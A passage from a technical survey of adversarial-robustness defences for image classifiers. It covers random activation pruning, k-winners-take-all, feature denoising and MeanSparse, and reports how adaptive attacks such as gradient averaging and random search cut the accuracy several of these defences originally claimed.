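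The number of draws controls the strength of the defence. With very many draws, almost every activation survives and the network behaves as before. With few draws, the network varies more from run to run but makes more mistakes. Most of the tests used as many draws as the layer has activations. In a large layer, an activation of average size then has about a 63% chance of surviving. The chance is about 95% for an activation three times the average size and about 10% for one a tenth of the average size.

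### The original tests

Dhillon and colleagues added pruning to every ReLU layer of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a small ResNet-20, which lowered its accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 83.3%. They recognised that an attacker who knew about the pruning would average the gradient over many random draws, and their main test was a single-step attack that averaged over 100. Using 1,000 draws made the attack stronger, but the pruned network was still more accurate than the ordinary one at budgets of one and two brightness levels. The 1,000-draw attack took about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors.

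They also ran an iterative attack that used steps of one brightness level and averaged 10 draws at each step. The table gives accuracy by the largest change allowed to any pixel value, in brightness levels.

| Network and attack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, attacked directly | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned network, attacked directly | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
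| Pruned network, attacked with images made for the ordinary one | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The impressive results in the second row come from a weak direct attack, as the third row shows. An attacker who ignored the pruning and attacked the ordinary network did far more damage than one who took the pruning into account. This is a version of the warning sign in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones. Dhillon and colleagues thought the difference arose because the pruned network's gradients were noisy and took a lot of computation. Whatever the cause, the robust accuracy at four levels could not be higher than 50.8%.

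Dhillon and colleagues compared pruning with dropout, a technique normally used only during training, which deletes activations with equal probability whatever their size. Keeping dropout on at test time gave no useful protection, whether or not the network had been trained with it. On a network trained without dropout, low dropout rates made little difference at small attack budgets and lowered accuracy at larger ones. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that training with dropout makes the network's outputs similar whichever activations are missing, so the attacker would face much the same target each time.

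Pruning seemed to combine well with adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 was 75.0% accurate on clean images without pruning and 74.1% with it. The two versions were about equally accurate at small budgets, but at budgets of 16 and 32 brightness levels, two and four times the usual one, the pruned version was 7.8 and 7.9 percentage points more accurate.

In a further test on networks that play Atari games, pruning lowered the score by 4.5% to 65.8% in all six games without an attack. When the networks were attacked, pruning raised the score in nearly every case.

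### The re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with projected gradient descent, averaging the gradient over 10 draws at each step. They also had to fix the backward pass, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. The rescaling step is a likely cause, since it divides by each activation's probability of surviving, which is tiny for tiny activations.

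With both changes, accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Pruning more or fewer activations made little difference. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% under a stricter test, in which an attack counted only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

Athalye and colleagues write that the method's designers evaluated it only with a single gradient step, but the published paper by Dhillon and colleagues contains the iterative test described above.

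The original paper's 76.7% and the re-evaluation's 9% were measured at almost the same budget, since four brightness levels are about 0.016. Both attacks averaged over 10 draws per step, so averaging alone cannot explain the difference. The number of steps probably contributed to the first evaluation's failure. The original attack took only as many steps as it needed to reach the edge of the budget, four in this case, whereas Athalye and colleagues generally used between 100 and 10,000. Small errors in a noisy gradient can cancel over hundreds of steps but not over four. The repaired numerical fault probably contributed too. The two figures are not an exact comparison, because Athalye and colleagues generally used a larger network for CIFAR-10.

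### Is a random network harder to attack in principle?

The game-theoretic argument correctly shows that the defender's best strategy may be random, but it does not establish that any particular random strategy is good. Dhillon and colleagues choose pruning and test it rather than solving the game for the best rule π.

Randomness helps a defence only to the extent that the random versions of the network have different weaknesses. Suppose a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two networks will classify an image. If every change the attacker is allowed to make fools at most one of them, the attacker can succeed at most half the time, so the coin toss helps. It makes no difference if some allowed change fools both.

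Pruned versions of a network are likely to share weaknesses, because they use the same weights and the rescaling keeps each layer's expected activations the same. This similarity preserves accuracy on clean images, but it also lets adversarial examples keep working. The last row of the table above supports this, since adversarial images made for the ordinary network also fooled many pruned versions.

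Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, provide more direct evidence. They tried two attacks on networks defended by pruning, dropout or noise. One averaged the gradient over 10 random draws, and the other switched the randomness off and attacked the plain network. The second worked about as well and needed only one gradient per step. When they sampled 200 gradients from each defended network, the values for a given pixel clustered around a single peak. Averaging works against such defences because the random gradients scatter around a common direction.

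More generally, for any random defence, the loss averaged over all draws is a deterministic function of the image. An attacker who follows its gradient is in effect attacking one fixed network, the average of the random ones, so the defence helps only if that average network is more robust than the original.

Randomness can even help an attacker who can retry. If an image fools the network in 20% of runs, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one success. The defender can prevent this by averaging the output over several runs, as Dhillon and colleagues did in their tests, but averaging also removes most of the unpredictability that the game-theoretic argument is based on.

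### Noise, dropout and switching

Dhillon and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the activations of their ResNet-20, which is simpler than pruning them. In one version they added a random number to each activation, and in another they multiplied each activation by a random factor close to 1. Neither version gave any robustness, and they could not explain why pruning appeared to work when noise did not. The re-evaluation suggests that pruning did not work either and only disrupted the attack more than the noise did.

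Noise looks better when the network trains with it, as in parametric noise injection, but the reversal that Popovic and colleagues found for noisy weights also occurs for noisy activations. One network with noisy activations had 55.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.9% for the network without noise, but its accuracy fell to 42.6% when the attack averaged the gradient.

The noisy network was nevertheless more accurate on clean images, at 82.1% compared with 78.1%. A plausible explanation is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in training, so the network learned from easier examples. It therefore lost less clean accuracy but also gained less robustness.

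Before their work on switching, some of the same researchers had proposed defensive dropout, which keeps dropout on during both training and use, possibly at different rates. Wang and colleagues measured how often PGD failed against it, averaged over several budgets. Dropping 70% of the activations in one layer raised the failure rate from 29.2% to only 32.6%, and lowered clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.0%. At a budget of 8/255, their attacks succeeded every time against dropout, activation pruning and Gaussian noise.

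Their own proposal, hierarchical random switching, is meant to give the random versions different weaknesses. They had trained several networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and found that the same attack produced quite different adversarial examples for each. To get this variety within a single network, their method divides it into blocks and gives each block several parallel channels with the same structure but different weights. On each run, a switch in every block picks one channel at random. Two blocks with 30 channels each allow 900 different paths.

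The designers train the blocks in order, starting with the first. They train the first block's channels separately, each as part of a complete network, and then freeze them. They train the second block's channels while the first block switches at random between its channels, so that every second-block channel learns to work with every first-block channel.

At 8/255, PGD succeeded in 51.1% of attempts against this defence, and a variant using the Carlini–Wagner loss succeeded in 54.5%. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Averaging over 10 draws raised the success rates only slightly, and attacking a single fixed path was less successful than attacking the switching network.

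These results are better than those for the other random defences, but they don't show how robust the network is. All the attacks were targeted, so the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class. Producing any wrong class is easier, so robust accuracy against untargeted attacks would probably be lower than these figures. Ten draws also cover only about 1% of 900 paths. Wang and colleagues chose this number after further draws brought no significant gain in a pilot test, but a white-box attacker has the weights of every channel and could average over hundreds of paths, or all of them. Averaging over all the paths would remove the randomness and leave a fixed ensemble of 900 related networks. Any remaining robustness would come from the variety of the channels, not from switching between them.

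The measurements are also consistent with obfuscated gradients. Among the defences Wang and colleagues tested, PGD failed more often against those whose gradients varied more from run to run. They take this as a reason to want more variation, but the same pattern would appear if the variation merely made the attack less efficient.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Many attackers cannot compute gradients, for example when they are attacking a commercial service that accepts an image and returns a label, perhaps with a score for each class. Averaging is harder for them because every draw requires another query, and the service may charge for queries or flag thousands of similar images as suspicious.

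In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add fresh Gaussian noise to one or more hidden layers on every query. This defence requires no retraining, and they adjust the noise so that clean accuracy falls by only a few percentage points.

Random pruning might work by misleading attacks such as Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack. Square Attack changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the true class's lead over the other classes shrinks. Each change has a small effect on the scores. If the noise from pruning has a larger effect, the attacker will often keep bad changes and throw away good ones.

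How often this happens depends on the ratio

R = (2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where ν is the variance of the defender's noise and μ the variance of the attacker's trial changes. The two gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to the noisy layer and to the image. The factor 2 arises because the scores before and after the change each contain fresh noise. If the network is roughly linear near the image and the trial changes are Gaussian, the probability of a wrong decision is (1/π) · arctan(√R). At R = 1 it is 25%, and for very large R it approaches 50%, when the attacker might as well toss a coin.

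An attacker who sends each image ten times and averages the scores divides R by ten. Starting from R = 1, the same formula gives a drop in the error rate from 25% to about 10%, but the attack needs ten times as many queries.

The noise gave considerable protection against attackers who did not average it out. Without noise, Square Attack with 10,000 queries per image reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG19, an older type of image classifier, to 0.1%. With noise in the hidden layers, accuracy under attack was 62.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.6%. Adding noise to the input image instead reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, but accuracy under attack was only 39.8%. Hidden-layer noise had a smaller advantage on most other networks, and input noise did better in a few tests.

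Nguyen and colleagues then let the attacker average the network's outputs over repeated queries. On a ResNet50 with noisy hidden layers, accuracy under Square Attack was 54.5% with 1,000 queries and no averaging. Sending each image ten times reduced it to 37.3%, even though the attacker could then try only a tenth as many changes within the same 1,000 queries. With 10,000 queries and the same averaging, accuracy fell to 21.1%. When the noise was added to the input instead, accuracy fell further, from 52.9% to 13.3%.

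*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports a similar result for hidden-layer noise, which it used as a baseline for its own defence. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a large perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the noise reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 70.9% and raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 668. The success rate of SignHunter, an attack that tries to find the sign of each gradient component, fell from 100% to 45.1%.

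In a separate test limited to 1,000 attack steps, Square Attack succeeded against the noise 58.9% of the time without averaging, 66.8% when averaging five queries per step and 71.6% when averaging ten. The average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 49 to about 3,500, partly because the stronger attack also succeeded on harder images. Randomised features therefore still slow down a query-only attacker, but how much this helps depends on how many queries the service allows.

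Several recent defences leave the activations alone and alter only the scores that the service returns. Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, which changes the scores but never the predicted label, so clean accuracy is unaffected. In the averaging test, with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, averaging raised the attacker's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5%, which was lower than for hidden-layer noise. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove the effect of the randomness with enough repeated queries.

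Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, conclude that a defence should not be random at all. An attacker can average away random errors but not a consistent bias, so their method alters the scores in a fixed way that points the attacker in a misleading direction. On an ImageNet classifier, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 30.1% of cases, compared with 36.2% against random logit scaling. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded against their defence in 33.8% of cases, so 30.1% slightly understates its worst case.

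Fixed distortions are vulnerable because an attacker can learn their pattern. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) examined a 2022 defence that makes the true class's lead appear to grow when it is shrinking. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the ordinary Square Attack, but 22.2% when the attacker reversed direction whenever progress stopped. Their replacement breaks the relation between true and reported scores into many short, disconnected pieces, and it kept 60.9% accuracy under the strongest of their four attacks. Input noise kept about 53% in the same comparison, and the adaptive attacks barely reduced its accuracy. However, none of these attacks averaged repeated queries, the method that weakened noise defences most in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

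Altering the scores does nothing against an attacker who uses only the label. Noise inside the network can help, because it sometimes changes the label of an image near the boundary between two classes. Against SignFlip, a label-only attack, hidden-layer noise raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 VGG19 from 6.4% to 76.5%, but input noise raised it to 86.0%. RayS, another label-only attack, was more effective than the score-based attacks even against the noisy networks.

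An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by transferring adversarial images from a substitute network. Nguyen and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They assume in their analysis that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's. If so, every adversarial example for the original network also fools the noisy network on average.

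## Does a discontinuous activation function stop attackers?

Random pruning makes the attacker's gradient vary from run to run, but the attacker can remove most of this variation by averaging over runs. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to disrupt the gradient without randomness. They cite research suggesting that accurate networks always have adversarial examples, and propose making these examples hard to find instead of eliminating them. Their network always gives the same output for the same image, but the output jumps when the image changes very slightly.

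### How k-winners-take-all works

The defence replaces only the activation function. ReLU treats each unit separately, whereas k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) compares all the units in a layer and keeps only the k largest values:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise.

Because layers differ in size, the designers fix the share of units each layer keeps, called the sparsity ratio γ. A layer with N units keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them, so a layer of 640 units keeps 64 when γ = 0.1. Networks with a small γ learn slowly, so to reach 0.1 without adversarial training, the designers train for 50 passes through the data at γ = 0.2, then lower γ by 0.005 every two passes.

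The output jumps when a small change to the image alters which units stay active. Suppose a layer keeps only its largest activation (k = 1) and sets the rest to zero. If the activations are 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00 and the output weights are 1, −1 and 0, the output is 3.00. If a slight change to the image raises the second activation by 0.02, to 3.01, that activation becomes the largest and the output drops to −3.01. With ReLU, the first two activations would both contribute, and the output would move only from 0.01 to −0.01.

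The gradient does not indicate this jump in advance. The second unit contributes nothing to the output until it wins, so until then the derivative of the output with respect to its activation is zero.

When unit j replaces unit i, both have about the same value x*, and the input to the next layer jumps by (Wⱼ − Wᵢ)x*, where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights leading out of the two units. In the example, the jump is (−1 − 1) × 3 = −6. With a smaller γ, units need a higher value to stay active, so x* and the jumps are larger.

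### Why the designers expected it to work

Xiao and colleagues prove that the jumps are dense in a wide layer. Their theorem concerns one layer with m inputs, random weights and no bias. Brightening or dimming the whole image by a constant factor does not change which units win in such a layer, so they measure only the part d of a change that is perpendicular to the image x. If the layer's width is at least of the order of

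(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every change with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β alters the set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that suffices. A PGD step is therefore likely to cross a jump, after which the gradient that chose the step no longer applies.

Training also needs gradients, but with respect to the weights. A second theorem shows that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, different training images have entirely different winners, so training can adjust the network's output for one image almost independently of the others. In real networks the winners overlap somewhat. But a weight update changes the winners for only a few images, and the training loss sums over many, so the jumps nearly vanish in the total.

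These theorems explain why a gradient at a single point misleads an attacker. They do not show that the network still gives the correct answer after a jump. The explanation of why training works suggests an attack, since an attacker can also smooth out the jumps by adding up the losses of many images.

Xiao and colleagues considered BPDA, an attack that replaces a layer with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They knew of no such approximation for a k-WTA network, and argued that even if one existed for a single layer, its errors would build up quickly over many layers.

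### The original results

The designers tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. The table shows accuracy under their most effective attack, with γ = 0.1 for the k-WTA networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| ReLU with adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% |

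Tramèr and colleagues re-tested both k-WTA networks and quote the last figure as 50.0%. They chose this defence because it obscures gradients on purpose. If it had worked, it would have contradicted the common view that obscuring gradients is a fundamental flaw.

They found several weaknesses in the original tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeated attempts, and may have stopped too early. Two of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, minimise the ℓ2 distance, although the budget limits the ℓ∞ distance. The paper also did not plot accuracy against perturbation size, which might have shown that the attacks were failing even at large budgets.

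The most serious omission was that the designers tried only one kind of black-box attack, the transfer attack, which reuses adversarial images made for another network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Attacks that query the network directly can do much better. For example, a defence that only rounded the logits to very fine steps would make gradient attacks fail, but an attacker could still change the image slightly and see whether the logits rise or fall.

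In Xiao and colleagues' experiments without adversarial training, the k-WTA network kept 71.2% accuracy on adversarial images made for another k-WTA network, but only 61.2% on images made for a ReLU network. These results cast doubt on their view that the strongest black-box attack uses images made on an independently trained copy of the target. PGD probably struggles with the jumps in the copy too, and so produces weak adversarial images.

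### Finding a direction on a jagged surface

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated widely without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and plotted the gap between the true class's logit and the next highest. The gap stayed almost constant over a short distance, then jumped to a new level and flattened again. The gradient on each flat stretch measures only the slope there, not the jumps at its edges.

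An attacker needs the trend in the loss across many patches. If the loss climbs like a staircase, rising by 1 at every 0.01 of distance and staying flat in between, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. But two points 0.06 apart differ in loss by 6, which gives the overall slope of 100.

The same idea works for an image. The attacker adds random noise δ to many copies of it and considers the average loss over the copies. This average changes smoothly as the image moves, because only a few copies cross a jump at any moment. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its gradient is

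∇ₓ E[L(x + δ)] = E[ δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) ] / 2σ².

Comparing the two copies in each pair shows whether the loss is higher in direction δ or in the opposite direction, and averaging these comparisons gives the direction for the next step.

The final attack used 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the whole perturbation budget, so it reached far beyond a single patch. Using many copies helps because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the loss were linear, the direction estimated from one pair of copies would have a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient, where 1 means perfect alignment. With 10,000 pairs, the cosine would be about 0.87.

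Tramèr and colleagues say they plan to estimate the gradient from differences in loss, as in the formula above, but the formula in their paper averages ordinary gradients at the noisy copies. That average would capture the typical slope of the patches but miss the jumps between them.

The attack reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the network without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the network with it. In the designers' tests, adversarial training with ReLU had kept accuracy at 43.6%, and Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for the network of Mądry and colleagues. k-WTA therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the network was trained on few effective adversarial examples. The eight-step PGD attack that generated the training images was subject to the same jumps as any other PGD attack.

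### Other tests of the same defence

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduced automatic checks for faulty attacks and applied them to k-WTA. One check compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001. The average difference was 41% for the k-WTA network, compared with 2% for an ordinary network and less than 0.1% for an adversarially trained one. Evaluators can therefore detect this kind of rough loss surface before running an attack.

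They also found a fault in the attack software. Widely used versions of PGD returned the last image they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. On a jagged surface, an image that fools the network can easily stop doing so at the next step, and this happened for 23% of the images in the k-WTA test. On 100 images, accuracy was 67% under a repeat of the original attack, and 35% and 28% under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. It fell to 9% when Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies, kept the best image and ran more steps. Their checks indicated that further steps could lower it again.

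Random search also works without averaging. An adversarially trained k-WTA network prompted the warning about black-box attacks in the AutoAttack paper. Croce and Hein found that the network kept 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, but only 20.44% under Square Attack, a random search limited to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack's remaining attack, FAB, failed on every image.

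These tests do not show whether the defence helps against an attacker who cannot see the weights and relies on transfer. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and Nguyen, 2020) examined this for nine defences. The attacker has some or all of the training images, labels them by querying the defended network, and trains a substitute network on those labels for a transfer attack.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse in almost all cases. This held whether the attacker had all the training images or only 1% of them. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the slight deficit on CIFAR-10 to differences between the two software libraries they used, not necessarily to the defence. They did not test k-WTA combined with adversarial training.

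The tests show that a rough loss surface increases the computation needed to find adversarial examples but does not remove them. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues needed two million noisy copies per image, whereas the original PGD attack took 40 steps. The increase is not always so large. Square Attack found most of the adversarial examples with a few thousand queries.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had examined. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other, which the paper does not name, did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether k-WTA has a smooth approximation, which BPDA would require, but their attack did not need one.

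### Later discontinuous activations

One later approach lets units compete in small groups and chooses each group's winner at random. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combines this approach with adversarial training. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) reports that under a 20-step PGD attack, the method raised accuracy from 54.36% to 83.4% on one network and from 49.24% to 81.87% on a smaller one. Clean accuracy also rose on the larger network, from 83.95% to 91.88%.

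*Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* also reports that the networks remained robust under AutoAttack and under attacks that average over the random draws of winners. These are better tests than k-WTA originally received, but they may not be enough. The attack that broke k-WTA averaged over noisy copies of the image, and a convincing test would combine this with averaging over the random draws. There appears to be no independent adaptive attack on this defence, and gains of about 30 percentage points should be tested with one.

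Quantised activations, which can take only a few values, raise the same problem because their derivatives are zero between steps. There is little evidence on whether they work as a defence. Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen defences, including EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision.

Spiking neural networks are also discontinuous, but because their units imitate nerve cells. Each unit adds up its input over time and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The pulse is all or nothing, so it has no useful derivative. Researchers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, the same technique as BPDA.

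An attacker can use a surrogate gradient too, but the choice of surrogate strongly affects the result. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that evaluators commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make the attack ineffective and the network look robust. Its tests attack each image with several surrogates until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a surrogate that adapts to the units' accumulated input, for attackers who do not know which surrogate the designer used.

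Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, calculate limits on how far any allowed change to the input can move the network's outputs, and train the network to keep its answers correct within those limits. This defence doesn't depend on hiding gradients. In their best case, it reduced the error under attack by 37.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7%.

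## Do feature denoising and suppression add to adversarial training?

Random pruning and k-winners-take-all mainly disrupted the attacker's gradients. Other researchers start from adversarial training and add a module that corrects the network's activations. The relevant measure is the module's gain over the same network trained in the same way without it.

Most of these modules work on feature maps. A layer of an image classifier usually arranges its activations in channels. Each channel is a feature map, a grid with one activation for each position in the image.

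### Denoising feature maps

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps for clean and adversarial photographs from ImageNet. Strong activations appeared mostly on the object in clean images, but also all over the background in adversarial ones. The disturbance grows from layer to layer, even though each pixel has changed only slightly. They judged this by eye and found it difficult to measure the noise in a way that allows comparisons between networks.

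Their denoising block replaces each position's activations with a weighted average over the whole map. If xᵢ is the vector of activations at position i, with one entry per channel, the average is

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ.

This is non-local means, a technique from image processing. The weight f is larger for positions with similar content, so the average for a patch of sky draws mainly on other patches of sky. In the version that worked best,

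f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) / √d) and C = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels. Dividing by C makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose an attack raises one activation by 3, and the average gives its position a weight of 0.1. If the weights stay the same, the average rises by only 0.3.

Averaging also removes useful detail, so the block adds its result to the original activations:

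zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ.

The matrix W, a 1×1 convolution, mixes the channels at each position. Training sets W, which determines how much the average contributes. Removing W lowered accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network did not train at all without the term xᵢ.

Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet, with each pixel changed by up to 16 brightness levels. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Clean accuracy also rose, from 62.3% to 65.3%. The paper compares its 55.7% with a previous best of 27.9%, but 24.6 points of that 27.8-point gain came from a different network and a better implementation of adversarial training.

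Extra parameters do not seem to explain the gain. In one control, the blocks kept W but did no averaging, so they had as many extra parameters as several of the denoising versions. In another, the researchers added four ordinary residual blocks. Every denoising version, even a plain average over 3×3 positions, did better than both controls under PGD. In networks trained only on clean images, the denoising blocks made no significant difference, as one would expect if they mainly remove noise that attacks cause.

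The results against black-box attacks were more mixed. The researchers used five attacks from a 2017 competition, doubled the perturbation limit to 32 levels, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. Accuracy was 43.1% without blocks, 44.1% with blocks that did no averaging, and 46.4% with non-local means. Blocks that averaged only over nearby positions scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, which was not clearly better than blocks that did no averaging.

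All the white-box attacks in these tests were targeted at a random wrong class, and the paper predates AutoAttack. The gain of about three points is therefore credible for the attacks tried, but the 42.6% figure does not measure the network's robust accuracy against untargeted attacks.

### Suppressing and recalibrating channels

A module can suppress the channels that contribute to wrong predictions instead of smoothing every channel. Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, compared channels in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In ordinary networks, adversarial images over-activated channels that count against the true class and under-activated channels that support it. Adversarial training reduced both effects.

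Yan's method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), tries to reduce them further. It multiplies each channel c by its own non-negative number:

z′_c = m_c z_c.

The multiplier m_c depends on how relevant the channel is to the true class. The true class is unknown at test time, so a small probe classifier makes a first estimate, and the CIFS module rates the channels by their relevance to the most probable classes. An attack that misleads the probe can therefore make the module strengthen the wrong channels. Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), a slightly earlier method, also chooses which channels to suppress for each image individually.

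Suppression can also discard useful information. Feature separation and recalibration (FSR) therefore splits the activations into a more robust and a less robust part, and tries to repair the second. In outline, it computes

z′ = m ⊙ z + R((1 − m) ⊙ z),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, the mask m has entries between 0 and 1, and R is a small trained network.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, use a similar design but split the activations by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Removing high frequencies from the input images hardly changed the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which suggests that these networks make little use of fine detail. The paper's module, HFDR, passes the high-frequency part through three convolutional layers and adds the low-frequency part back unchanged.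 An extra term in the training loss keeps the network from underusing the high-frequency part.

### Activation Amplification and Attenuation

The newest of these modules is Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), which Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues introduced in June 2026 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They took the idea from methods that rescale activations to detect inputs unlike the training data. Their module processes a layer as follows.

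1. Average each channel over all positions, and use a learned matrix to turn these averages into a mask with m_c close to 0 or 1 for each channel.
2. Add up the absolute activations, once over all channels (s₁) and once over the channels that the mask selects (s₂).
3. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which lies between 0 and 1.
4. Set r_c = f for selected channels and r_c = 1 − f for the others.
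5. Multiply each channel by 1 − r_c to attenuate it, or by 1 + r_c to amplify it.

If s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 500, then f is about 0.90. Attenuation leaves the selected channels with 10% of their original strength and the others with 90%. Amplification raises the selected channels to 190% and the others to 110%.

The network uses only attenuation at test time. The amplified activations serve as a bad example during training. One extra loss term penalises the network when the attenuated version of an adversarial image has a higher classification loss than the amplified version:

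L_rank = max( L(attenuated) − L(amplified), 0 ).

Another pulls the attenuated logits for an adversarial image towards those for the clean image and away from the amplified ones.

The mask seems to find channels the network can do without. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% when Gonçalves and colleagues deleted the selected channels, and 32.4% when they deleted all the others. They made the mask differentiable to avoid the hard selection of the largest values that had caused trouble for k-winners-take-all.

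### MeanSparse

MeanSparse needs no training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a finished, adversarially trained network and pass the training images through it once, to measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel. They then insert the following rule before each activation function:

a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a′ = a otherwise.

The same α applies throughout the network. A larger α blocks more variation and eventually lowers clean accuracy, so α is chosen by trying several values and keeping one that leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

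The rule comes from a penalty on the number of activations that differ from their channel's mean. Keeping an activation at distance d from the mean adds a fixed penalty c, whereas replacing it with the mean adds d²/2. Replacement adds the smaller penalty when d is less than √(2c), so the rule removes small deviations and keeps large ones. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, although an attacker can still exploit them.

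In a channel with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the rule with α = 0.2 replaces every activation between 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.5. In each row below, the attack raises the activation by 0.15.

| Clean activation | Attacked activation | Clean output | Attacked output | Change after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

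The rule removes changes that stay inside the band, leaves changes outside it as they are, and enlarges changes that cross its edge. The defence can therefore help only if the attack causes many small changes near the mean and few that cross the edge. If a channel's activations follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie in the band at α = 0.2.

The rule does little for a network without adversarial training. On one such ResNet-18, it raised accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 49.1% to 52.1%, but accuracy at 4/255 was still practically zero.

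### How large are the gains?

The table gives each module's gain over adversarial training alone. Gonçalves and colleagues measured the results for CAS, CIFS, A3 and the first FSR row, using the official code for the older methods. Zhang and colleagues measured the second FSR row and HFDR. WideResNets are wider versions of the ResNet, and Swin-L is a large transformer.

| Module | Backbone | Images | Budget | Attack | Without | With | Gain |
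|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature denoising | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 16/255 | targeted PGD, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | +3.4 |
| CAS | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.40% | −0.88 |
| CIFS | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 43.65% | −0.63 |
| FSR | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 44.28% | 45.92% | +1.64 |
| FSR | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 51.69% | 53.03% | +1.34 |
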